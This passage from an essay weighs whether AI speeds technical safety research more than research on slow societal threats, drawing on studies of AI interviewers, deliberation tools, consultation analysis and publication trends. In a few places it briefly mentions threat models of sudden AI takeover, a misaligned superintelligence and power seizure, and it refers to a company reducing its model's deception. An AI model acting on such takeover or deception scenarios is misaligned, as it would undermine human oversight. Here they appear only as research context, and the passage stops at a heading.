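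Researchers usually learn these things by spending time with insiders. In an interview, they can ask an official to describe how they decided their last claim, because officials asked about the usual procedure tend to repeat the manual. By sitting in the office, researchers can see which documents officials open before clicking "approve". On a secondment, a researcher works inside the organisation for some months and hears what colleagues tell each other but not visitors. An AI assistant can't shorten this work much, because researchers have to wait for some of what they need to observe, such as the last week of the month.

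Technical researchers need insiders too, as the team investigating the Hugging Face attack did at OpenAI. But that team had to understand only one company, while researchers studying a hundred firms would have to learn the habits of each.

### Turning talk into text

The opposing case is that AI tools are now writing this knowledge down. Minute, a UK government tool for officials, transcribes and summarises meetings, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government’s AI system ‘Humphrey’ set to review thousands of public consultations*. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes that, as people work with their AI assistants, the assistants also store decisions, the reasons behind them and lessons from past failures. A colleague's assistant could look these up later, without anyone having to arrange a meeting to pass the knowledge on.

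Agents might also find knowledge that is scattered among many employees. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent pieced together the description of a database table by questioning the staff of simulated companies. It achieved a recall of 94.9%, often without contacting the employee who was the original source of the information. This is promising for search, but the simulated employees had no reason to withhold knowledge to protect their careers, and a description of a table is easy to put into words.

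The dates on such records may be their most valuable feature for research on slow threats. If the benefits office had transcribed its case meetings since before it bought the AI system, a researcher could compare how officials argued about claims then and now. In the 38-month example, a usable baseline saved far more time than a better assistant did.

The records will still miss a lot. *Hivemind* claims to capture only "residues" of unwritten knowledge, the traces that surface while somebody works with an AI. An official who approves a claim without reading it leaves no explanation to store. Putting workplace conversations through an AI can also strip them of context. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes a trial at a small consulting firm of an AI system that prompted staff to give each other feedback on their behaviour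 in meetings. Most declined, often because the prompts did not fit the meeting they had just had, and they missed the context of a face-to-face conversation.

People who know that a machine is transcribing may also save awkward remarks for private conversation, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. AI can supply part of this input, sometimes very quickly, but the transcripts belong to the organisation, so outside researchers still need its permission to see them.

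### Telling a machine

An organisation that doesn't trust researchers can end a study by refusing access. If it grants access but its staff don't trust the researchers, the study continues with polite, safe answers, which may be worse. AI interviewers could make people more candid if they hold back for fear that another person will judge them.

The largest experiment on this did not use AI. *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal* (Peterman, Dione and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 3,400 women and girls either to a face-to-face interview or to hear the questions privately through a computer. Reported violence by a partner was 4 to 7 percentage points higher in the computer group, and reported violence by other people was 6 to 12 points higher. These are differences in what people disclosed, and the true rates may be higher still.

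Embarrassment seems to have a similar effect when the listener is an AI. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a large credit-card debt. Most wanted to explain it to a human adviser if medical bills had caused it, but not if frivolous spending had. In another, people described an embarrassing problem of their own and were paid more for disclosing more. They offered justifications 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI. A financial adviser might be glad to hear fewer excuses, but a sociologist might miss them because they show which rule the speaker thinks they have broken.

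Other experiments suggest the opposite. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with them being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose private information was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the in-person doctor and the chatbot was 0.59 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

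The gap between the chatbot and the online doctor could be due to chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people distrust chatbots more than other online consultations. It was also a poor test of that comparison, because people who saw the online doctor mostly believed they had seen a machine. They rated their agreement that it was a machine at 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for those who saw the chatbot. The consultation was also imaginary, so nobody disclosed anything.

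*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of what an AI writes from the effect of what people think of AI. In two experiments, 492 German students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner whose answers had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. When the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the model than to real people after the most personal questions. When they believed it was an AI, they felt less close and wrote shorter replies. PsyPost reports a related finding, that users disclosed more to chatbots introduced as human.

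So the model could build rapport, but the label reduced it. Researchers can't just drop the label, because consent usually requires telling people whom they are talking to. The effect may fade as people get used to AI. Kleinert and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, with a model that is now very old.

The smaller studies are just as mixed. In follow-up surveys for *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing money, crime and violence with an AI as with a person, but only six people preferred the AI. Some interviewees in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt less social pressure with a bot, while others made less effort because nobody was listening. The paper concludes that bots may make it easier for people to start disclosing things but limit how much depth they go into. Shallow answers would be a serious drawback for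 someone trying to learn an office's unwritten habits. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review, recommends AI interviewers for sensitive topics, but also for studies in which follow-up questions aren't crucial.

The strongest evidence on real outcomes comes from hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying for the first months, although human recruiters still made the decisions. These results may not carry over to research interviews with officials, who have little to gain from discussing their own failings, whereas the applicants wanted something from the interview.

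The experiments differ in their topics, models and definitions of disclosure. The results may mean that people tell a machine more when they fear embarrassment, and less when they worry about what will happen to their answers. An official who has stopped reading the files might have both worries, and an AI interviewer would ease only the first. Eric So warns that companies lose the advantage of a non-judgmental AI if customers think a person will read what they typed. None of these experiments involved asking employees about their own employer, the case that matters most here.

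Researchers could let people edit their answers before submitting them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested this with an interview chatbot. People who had an AI suggest edits removed more sensitive details than those who edited alone, although they felt no more in control of their privacy. Such edits protect the people interviewed but may remove details the researcher needs.

AI interviewers can also alter the opinions they record. According to *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, people's views on immigration and tariffs became slightly more polarised after they justified those views to an AI. A researcher who used AI to interview the same officials every month for two years would still have to ask whether the interviews had caused some of the change in the officials' opinions.

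Even a perfect interviewer would not persuade the head of the office to allow the study, because that person will want to know who is responsible if confidential claims leak or a newspaper reports the findings. A university can sign an agreement and face consequences for breaking it. AI can draft the agreement, which probably saves a few days out of the six months.

### When readers know an AI wrote it

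Trust also matters after a study is finished, when people decide whether to believe it. The quality of AI-assisted writing no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), readers with expertise in machine learning rated research abstracts that a model had edited above those written entirely by people or entirely by a model. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited abstracts drafted by either a person or an AI, without knowing which. Reviewers' acceptance rates for the two groups of edited abstracts did not differ significantly (p = 0.346), though this does not prove that the two were equally good.

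*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites studies in which readers found the same news less credible once they learned that a machine had written it. It also cites a survey in which only 19% of people were comfortable reading AI-generated news, and 30% were comfortable with news that mixed human and AI work. But readers rarely detect AI writing without cues or experience.

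If researchers disclose how much an AI did, some readers will discount a sound result, but hiding it gives readers a better reason for distrust if somebody finds out later. The problem may be worse for research on slow threats, because a firm or a politician who dislikes the findings can attack the use of AI without answering the evidence. A report that AI is eroding human judgement would be especially easy to attack this way if an AI had written it. No experiment appears to have tested whether officials discount AI-assisted research, and they may not react as newspaper readers do.

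### Accuracy and acceptance

Suppose the study shows that officials can no longer decide claims without AI. The city could make them decide every tenth claim unaided, which would keep their skills up but delay payments. Claimants might prefer faster payments, the officials' union might want the practice, and the mayor might have promised to cut costs. Even an accurate finding could leave them disagreeing about what to do.

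*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientists' term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept a decision as fair when they don't get their way. This consent depends less on the outcome than on whether the procedure seemed fair. Without it, the losing side may ignore the decision or reverse it after the next election.

Slow threats add a further difficulty because they often raise the question of who should hold power. If experts decided for the public how much influence it should keep, that decision would itself take away some of the public's influence. The same would be true if an AI decided, and probably more so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment from 2020 in which people saw AI decisions in public administration as less legitimate than human ones. They were more accepting when the AI supported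 officials, and consistently rejected decisions made by AI alone.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might still help people reach agreement among themselves. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

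1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the statements.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or a few of the leading statements to rank for themselves.
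5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose the system is choosing between statements A, B and C for a group of five people. It predicts that two would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one person likes B best, so B would come last if everyone had a single vote. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. The Schulze method, one of the voting rules the system can use, compares statements in pairs and therefore picks B. When the developers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

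The participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators just over 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, and the developers replicated the findings with a representative sample of people in the UK. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

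The machine wrote a statement in seconds, whereas a human mediator needed several minutes. This greatly speeds up the mediator's work but saves the group little time, since it spent about 15 minutes on each question. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives, which could remove most of that effort. But if people accept the result because they took part, delegating might also remove their reason for accepting it.

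Critics object to the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly agree. They write that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of the output, and that designers have to choose how much weight to give a dissenting minority, a choice that someone must have the authority to make.

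### Who would take part

The people in the 2024 experiment had agreed to use the system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the earlier decision of whether to join. They showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, and randomly assigned each task to an AI or a human. Each person saw three tasks of each kind.

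AI lowered people's interest in taking part by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and their rating of the discussion's quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22). These effects are small and concern imagined discussions, so a good experience with such a system might reverse them. But people disliked AI most in some of the tasks its advocates find most promising, including summarising arguments and combining opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They minded it less for checking facts.

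People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no such reluctance, while those who saw high risks were more reluctant than average. An AI-run discussion about AI's influence on society would therefore tend to lose the people most worried about that influence. Organisers could recruit more sceptics to restore the balance, but those who agreed to come might not be typical sceptics.

Fulay and colleagues tried using AI to help people understand each other rather than to draft a compromise. Their AI interviewer completed more than 90 spoken interviews in two days, each lasting 45 minutes and covering a person's life and views on subjects such as the minimum wage. A second tool displayed each person's predicted support for a policy and let others hear clips of them describing their experiences. In an experiment with 181 online workers, Fulay and colleagues varied whether people were interviewed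 and whether they used the display, then showed everyone decisions that went against their stated preferences.

People who had used the display trusted the process more, considered it more legitimate and understood other people's views better. It did not consistently make them more curious about people who disagreed or more willing to talk to them. The participants also had little at stake, since a vote among online workers cannot change the minimum wage. Still, the experiment suggests that AI can strengthen legitimacy in some circumstances. In-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A cheaper way of hearing other people's experiences could reach many more, though each person would still have to spend time listening.

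### Fifty thousand replies

Governments already use AI in a more routine kind of participation, sorting public comments on proposals by theme. The UK government built a tool called Consult to do this and used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking it.

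The government estimates that officials spend 75,000 days a year on such work. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports around 500 consultations a year, so each takes 150 days on average. If the water review had needed an average amount of work, taking 24 hours instead of 150 eight-hour days would be a 50-fold speed-up for this step. With so many responses, it would probably have needed more, making the speed-up larger. But the 24 hours exclude the time the team spent reviewing stakeholders' responses in detail by hand.

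Consult seems about as accurate as people. The government reports an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tool assigns most of the themes that reviewers assigned and few that they didn't. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government's other, more flattering comparison is misleading because it gives Consult two chances to agree and each group only one. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But a tool that independently agreed with each group only 59% of the time would agree with at least one of them 83% of the time.

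Sorting replies is only part of a consultation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the public has 12 weeks to reply, officials take 12 weeks to sort the replies, and ministers take 24 weeks to decide. If Consult cuts the sorting to half a week, the whole process takes 36.5 weeks instead of 48, making it about 1.3 times as fast.

Whether the public accepts this use of AI depends on how much of the work people still do. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 sessions in which 144 people learned about and discussed Consult. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about it and 18% negative. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and 85% chose human oversight as one of the most important safeguards. Participants wanted officials to check more of the replies on sensitive subjects. Research on slow threats would often involve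 such subjects, so the extra checking would take up some of the time that AI saves.

The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes one government's consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, in which AI helped to summarise the responses but staff still read and checked every one.

Some participants in Nesta's sessions worried that tools like Consult might affect democracy in the longer term, for example by changing how many people respond to consultations and who they are. That would itself be a slow threat, but a fairly easy one to monitor if departments keep comparable records from before they adopt the tool. They would need to start soon, because the tool already has a waiting list and the government plans to offer it across all departments in 2027 (UK government, *Consult*, 2026).

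Sorting replies faster also won't address the main complaint about public consultations unless ministers act on those replies. In a 2023 survey cited by the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a consultation.

### A report for thirty governments

The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to get governments with very different interests to accept the same evidence. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, called for it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the experts had full discretion over its content. Governments took part through an advisory panel, with one representative each from 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the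 OECD.

Under the rules, the panel gave only technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report (2026) and did not write it. The report endorses no particular policy, so a government can accept the evidence without accepting anyone else's laws. Panel members are also supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. This gives each country someone who knows how the report was produced and can defend it.

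The arrangement is not entirely neutral. The UK government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits inside the UK's AI Security Institute, as IISD, a research institute, notes. A government's participation also doesn't show that it will act on the findings. No study appears to have compared how governments respond to this report with how they respond to an equally good one written without their involvement.

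The process also takes time. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI could summarise the scientific literature in far less than a year, but a summary that no government had commented on would lose much of its purpose. The representatives have to read the drafts, and probably consult colleagues at home, before they can support the result.

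Experts can also avoid policy more easily on some subjects than others. They can report how well a model writes malicious code without recommending a law, but if they report that citizens have too little influence over the state, they have already taken a political position, because "too little" implies a standard for how much influence citizens should have.

### Does legitimacy limit the research or only the response?

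A sceptic could reply that all of this concerns what happens after the research, so a lack of legitimacy delays laws but doesn't affect the research itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their findings on young workers without asking whether the public accepted their definition of an exposed occupation, and Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment in chats using their own definition.

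That is largely true of a single study, but less true of a field that has to agree on whether things are getting worse. Suppose a researcher examines 100 major decisions at a company in each of two years, with these hypothetical results.

| How the company decided | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decided without AI | 30 | 35 |
| AI recommended and a manager approved | 60 | 50 |
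| AI decided alone | 10 | 15 |

If a decision counts as AI's only when no manager approves it, AI's share of decisions rose from 10% to 15%. But if a manager's approval is usually a formality, AI's share fell from 70% to 65%. People therefore lost influence under the first assumption and regained some under the second. It would help to know how carefully managers read the recommendations, but how much care makes a decision the manager's own is partly a judgement about responsibility. Managers, their employees and the company's customers may judge it differently.

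AI can reduce this problem. An agent could calculate the trend under 20 definitions as easily as under one, and readers could see which conclusions depend on the choice. A researcher can publish all 20 without anyone's approval. But governments that collect an indicator every year and act when it crosses a threshold have to pick one definition and keep it, because changing it breaks the comparison over time. The need for legitimacy therefore adds little time to a paper, but it may add years to setting up a measure that people will act on.

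### Standards and audits

The harder objection for proposition (b) is that technical work needs legitimacy too. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its formula for allocating donated kidneys. The old system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it treated the elderly and different demographic groups fairly, and whether it ignored medical urgency. Rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. A computer can apply such a formula almost instantly, but the process of changing it took 20 years and required people to argue about whose claim should count for more.

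AI safety standards raise similar questions. An evaluation might show that a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts. Engineers can make that figure more precise, but they can't use it to determine whether 2% is acceptable, or whether the company that profits from the model should decide. Audits have the same problem. Critics questioned the independence of the METR investigation because OpenAI had set its terms. The International AI Safety Report deals mostly with technical evidence, but governments still wanted a say in how experts put it together.

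The objection is right that technical safety research needs legitimacy too. The two kinds of research differ in when they need it and how many people have to agree. In July, OpenAI could shut down a computing service without asking the public, and a developer that finds a way to make its model less deceptive can use it the same week. Technical researchers can therefore finish much useful work before anyone outside the company has to accept it. Someone who wants to measure human influence over company decisions faces disagreement while still choosing what to count.

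This advantage depends partly on how little the law currently requires of developers. If legislators made an independent audit a condition of releasing a model, somebody would have to decide who may audit, what auditors may see and how often a model may fail, and faster evaluations would not settle any of those questions.

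## Whether research on slow threats falls further behind

Proposition (c), that research on slow threats falls further behind as AI assistance grows, depends partly on how many people work in the field, how quickly the threats develop, and what "behind" means. Long studies and reluctant officials are therefore not enough to establish it.

### Three ways of being behind

Researchers on slow threats might fall behind by producing fewer results than technical researchers, getting a smaller share of the people and money, or learning too little to deal with the threats in time. A field can fall further behind technical research even as its researchers get closer to knowing enough to deal with the threat they study.

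Suppose each field finishes ten studies a year without AI. Researchers need 150 studies to understand a certain slow threat well enough to counter it. That takes them 15 years, and the damage becomes irreversible after 20, so they have five years to act on the findings. AI then makes technical research 6.9 times as fast and research on slow threats 1.6 times as fast, the speed-ups calculated earlier for a project that AI can mostly automate and one that it can't. Technical researchers now finish 69 studies a year, 53 more than the 16 finished by researchers on slow threats. But the 150 studies now take only 9.4 years, which leaves more than ten years to act on them.

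The same AI may also make the damage happen sooner. If firms and agencies hand over their decisions to AI twice as fast, the damage becomes irreversible after ten years, about seven months after the researchers finish. If the threat speeds up by a factor of more than 2.1, they finish too late. The figure of 6.9 for technical research doesn't affect whether they finish in time.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this "intelligence explosion" is more likely than not this century, and expect it to change the speed and order in which society's problems arrive. Institutions would probably change less than technology, but if they changed even three times as fast as they do now, a 1.6-fold speed-up in research on slow threats would not keep pace.

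Faster change makes some studies easier. If officials lose their skills twice as fast, a researcher can detect the loss in half the time, but everyone else also has half as long to respond.

### Where the people should go

AI may speed up technical safety research more than research on slow societal threats. In a standard economic model, whether people should then move into technical research or out of it depends on how well results from one field can substitute for results from the other.

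Let L₁ be the number of people in technical research and L₂ the number studying slow threats. A₁ and A₂ are the results each person produces in a year. With equal weight on both fields, overall safety Y is

Y = ((A₁L₁)^r + (A₂L₂)^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of result replaces the other. When it is close to zero, neither is much use without the other, like a lock and its key. When it is very high, they are almost interchangeable. The best division of people is the one where an extra person would add as much to safety in either field, which gives

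L₁/L₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(σ − 1)

The table applies this to 100 researchers who start out evenly divided and each produce one result a year. AI raises A₁ to 6.9 and A₂ to 1.6.

| | People on slow threats | Results on slow threats | Technical results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| With AI, σ = 0.5 | 67 | 108 | 224 |
| With AI, σ = 1 | 50 | 80 | 345 |
| With AI, σ = 2 | 19 | 30 | 560 |

If safety needs both kinds of result (σ = 0.5), two thirds of the researchers should work on slow threats, because AI makes technical results plentiful and leaves knowledge about slow threats as the main shortage. If technical results can replace that knowledge (σ = 2), only 19% should work on slow threats, because the rest can do more by producing the technical results that AI has made easier to produce.

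Technical researchers produce at least twice as much in every row with AI, even when most people have moved to the other field. A gap in output therefore isn't evidence that people are in the wrong field. The bottom row is more worrying because research on slow threats produces less there than it did before AI. A planner who wrongly believed that σ was 2 would cut that research when it mattered most.

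People who disagree about priorities often make different assumptions about σ without stating them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose their influence without any AI seeking power. If so, technical research that prevents AI from seeking power cannot replace research on that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe and criticise the opposite view, that a misaligned superintelligence would make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve those problems for us. On that view, technical work done now would substitute for nearly everything else.

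The model weights the fields equally, but someone who thinks a sudden AI takeover is far more likely than a slow loss of influence would weight them differently. It also ignores the time researchers need to retrain when they change fields, such as an interpretability researcher learning to interview well. The speed-ups measure how long work takes, whereas A should measure how much work each person completes in a given time. If running more studies at once raised A₂ to 6.9 as well, an even split would be best for any value of σ.

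Nobody decides how many researchers work on each problem. Companies pay for research they can use, and a crisis can quickly draw people to a topic, as the Hugging Face attack seems to have done at OpenAI. Researchers also consider their careers when choosing topics, and AI may change which topics are good for a career.

### Topics with plenty of data

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature*. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 relied on AI methods. Scientists who used these methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

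AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, much as Zampa did with economics abstracts. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its most distant member. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. Later papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

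Hao and colleagues found that scientists' adoption of AI for a topic was related to how much data was available, but almost unrelated to the topic's funding priority or original impact. The link to data matters most for slow threats, because a young researcher who wants to publish quickly with AI has a reason to choose a topic where the data already exist, and nobody has a dataset of how many corporate decisions AI makes. Zampa's result that agents write better papers on crowded topics also suggests that research on slow threats could fall further behind.

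The 4.63% figure, however, compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Most used older methods, such as programs that classify images. The study also left out social science. AI teams were smaller, averaging 1.99 junior scientists compared with 2.89 on other teams. In principle this frees people for other subjects, but Hao and colleagues did not track where they went.

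Studies of the years since ChatGPT show little narrowing so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 by comparing the vocabulary of random pairs. Physics and mathematics papers were about as varied in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers became more alike, but the trend was almost linear and began years before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions showed that most of the apparent change came from journals standardising their formats.

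Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that more scientists were branching out into new fields. They followed 775,323 mostly biomedical researchers. In 2022, 30.4% published in a field that was new to them. By 2025, 35.5% did, compared with the roughly 29% expected from the earlier trend. Publications also became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics. Researchers whose writing showed more signs of AI branched out the most, but they had already branched out more than others before 2022, so AI may not be the cause.

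These results can all be true, because Hao and colleagues studied papers that use AI as a scientific method, while many of the people in the other two studies probably used it only to write. A biologist can also enter a new field and still choose one with plenty of data. Zheng and colleagues found that more biomedical researchers were also publishing in technical fields, especially engineering. For proposition (c), it would be more useful to know whether political scientists and sociologists are leaving their subjects for technical ones, but none of the three studies can show that.

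### Has social science produced less?

If AI helps technical research more, the number of papers should have risen less in social science. The best data show the opposite.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before formal publication. They identified each author's first abstract with signs of AI-assisted writing. They then compared how the number of papers the author posted changed after that abstract with the change for similar authors whose abstracts showed no such signs. They excluded core AI subjects, where output was growing quickly for other reasons.

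| Archive | Main subjects | Rise in output after adopting AI | Rise among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 36.2% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% | Between the other two |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 59.8% | 46.2% |

Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, 43% on arXiv and almost 89% on SSRN, probably because AI saves more time for people writing in a second language. But language doesn't fully explain why social scientists gained more, because the rise on SSRN is still about twice that on arXiv in the right-hand column, which contains mostly native speakers.

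More likely, these figures mainly measure writing. If social scientists spend more of their time drafting long arguments, a tool that drafts text will raise their output more, even if it doesn't help with their interviews. The data also end in June 2024, before agents could carry out much research. The effect would be exaggerated if authors who were posting more papers for unrelated reasons were therefore more likely to post one that looked AI-assisted. And more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Among manuscripts with signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were less likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among other manuscripts, those with more complex prose were more likely to do so.

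The gains in social science have kept growing. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that AI-assisted writing raised the output of social and behavioural scientists in journals outside the top 5% by about 19% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 71% in 2025. Output also rose in the top 5% of journals, by an estimated 81% in 2025. The absolute gain is modest, at roughly half a paper per researcher in 2025.

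How much a field's output rises also depends on how many of its researchers adopt AI, and adoption varies between fields. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, compared with up to 9% in mathematics. They did not cover SSRN. In an invented example, 40% of computer scientists adopt AI and produce 36% more, while 20% of sociologists adopt it and produce 60% more. Output would then rise by about 14% in computer science and 12% in sociology, even though each sociologist who adopted AI gained more.

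These findings are evidence against the simple claim that AI has left social science behind. They provide little evidence about the field studies that proposition (b) concerns, because a preprint count includes a three-year study of a benefits office and an afternoon's analysis of old survey data as one paper each. If most of the growth is in analyses of existing data, researchers studying slow threats could publish more every year while learning less about anything that requires fieldwork. Hao and colleagues' finding about data makes this a reasonable worry, but nobody seems to have tested it.

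### The case for waiting

Some people accept that research on slow threats is behind but don't think it matters much. If AI will soon do this research far better than people can, the work people do today may be wasted.

Toby Ord gave a general version of this argument in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He wrote that we are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who studies a distant threat may pick the wrong threat or the wrong way to address it. Other people might solve the problem anyway, or later build tools that make it easy. He thought specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

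But Ord also described work that is worth more when people do it early:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether a field is working on the right things. A correction saves more the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement** covers training and better organisation, but also gaining political or other influence.
- **Growth** brings in people and money that can be used later.
- **Serial depth** matters when each stage has to wait for the one before it, as with the floors of a skyscraper.

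He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He was also writing when experts in one survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which seemed to leave plenty of time. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord has since argued that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the mix of work people do collectively. For slow threats, this is a reason not to rely entirely on AI researchers arriving by a particular date.

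MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting is sometimes right. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, paying more chemists to search by hand today has limited value. They recommend early work on problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, and on problems where the chance to act will disappear. They doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up the negotiation of new institutions and treaties, which takes years. People who will make important decisions also need time to learn the background.

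### What nobody can go back and observe

A simple calculation shows why waiting suits some research better than other research. If a project takes T months today and a future assistant will speed it up by a factor of S, waiting for the assistant gets the result sooner only if the wait is shorter than

T × (1 − 1/S)

A future AI that could do a 38-month project 6.9 times as fast would save more than 32 months, so it is worth waiting two years for. The invented study of the benefits office also takes 38 months, but better AI could speed it up only 1.25 times, so waiting is worthwhile only if that AI arrives within eight months.

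The researcher can also do better by testing the officials now and leaving the analysis until later. The study has to wait for the officials to change anyway, so waiting for better AI during that time adds no delay. If the researcher puts off the first round of tests, the office will already have introduced its AI system, and no later assistant can test the officials as they were before it.

Ord's point about nearsightedness still applies, because the researcher may record the wrong things. One remedy is to keep material that others can reinterpret. A recording of an official explaining a decision might help someone answer a question that nobody has thought of yet, as ADP's payroll records did, whereas a test score is useful only for the question the test was designed to answer. Keeping such recordings for years raises problems of privacy and consent, and some officials who would take a short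 test might refuse to let researchers keep a recording.

Building trust probably can't wait either. A research group that has worked with a city for five years without leaking its confidential files can ask for more access more credibly than a new group with a better AI. In Ord's terms, building this trust is self-improvement, because it creates a lasting influence. His framework therefore supports building relationships and agreeing on measures now, and postponing mainly the detailed analysis, though people might cite it as a reason to leave slow threats until later.

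A supporter of waiting could answer that a very capable AI might use officials' emails, case notes and meeting transcripts to reconstruct how they reasoned in 2026. That might well work for some questions, but not for unwritten habits or deleted files.

Waiting also assumes that people will still be able to act on what AI tells them. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, a response to MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that failing to govern these problems weakens society's ability to make safe decisions, even if very powerful AI doesn't arrive this decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that people who use AI to seize power would also control the superintelligence that everyone else hoped would restore the balance. A slow loss of influence creates much the same difficulty even if nobody seizes power, because citizens who have already lost their say over the state may not be able to make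 it commission the research or act on the results.

### Building tools for the problem

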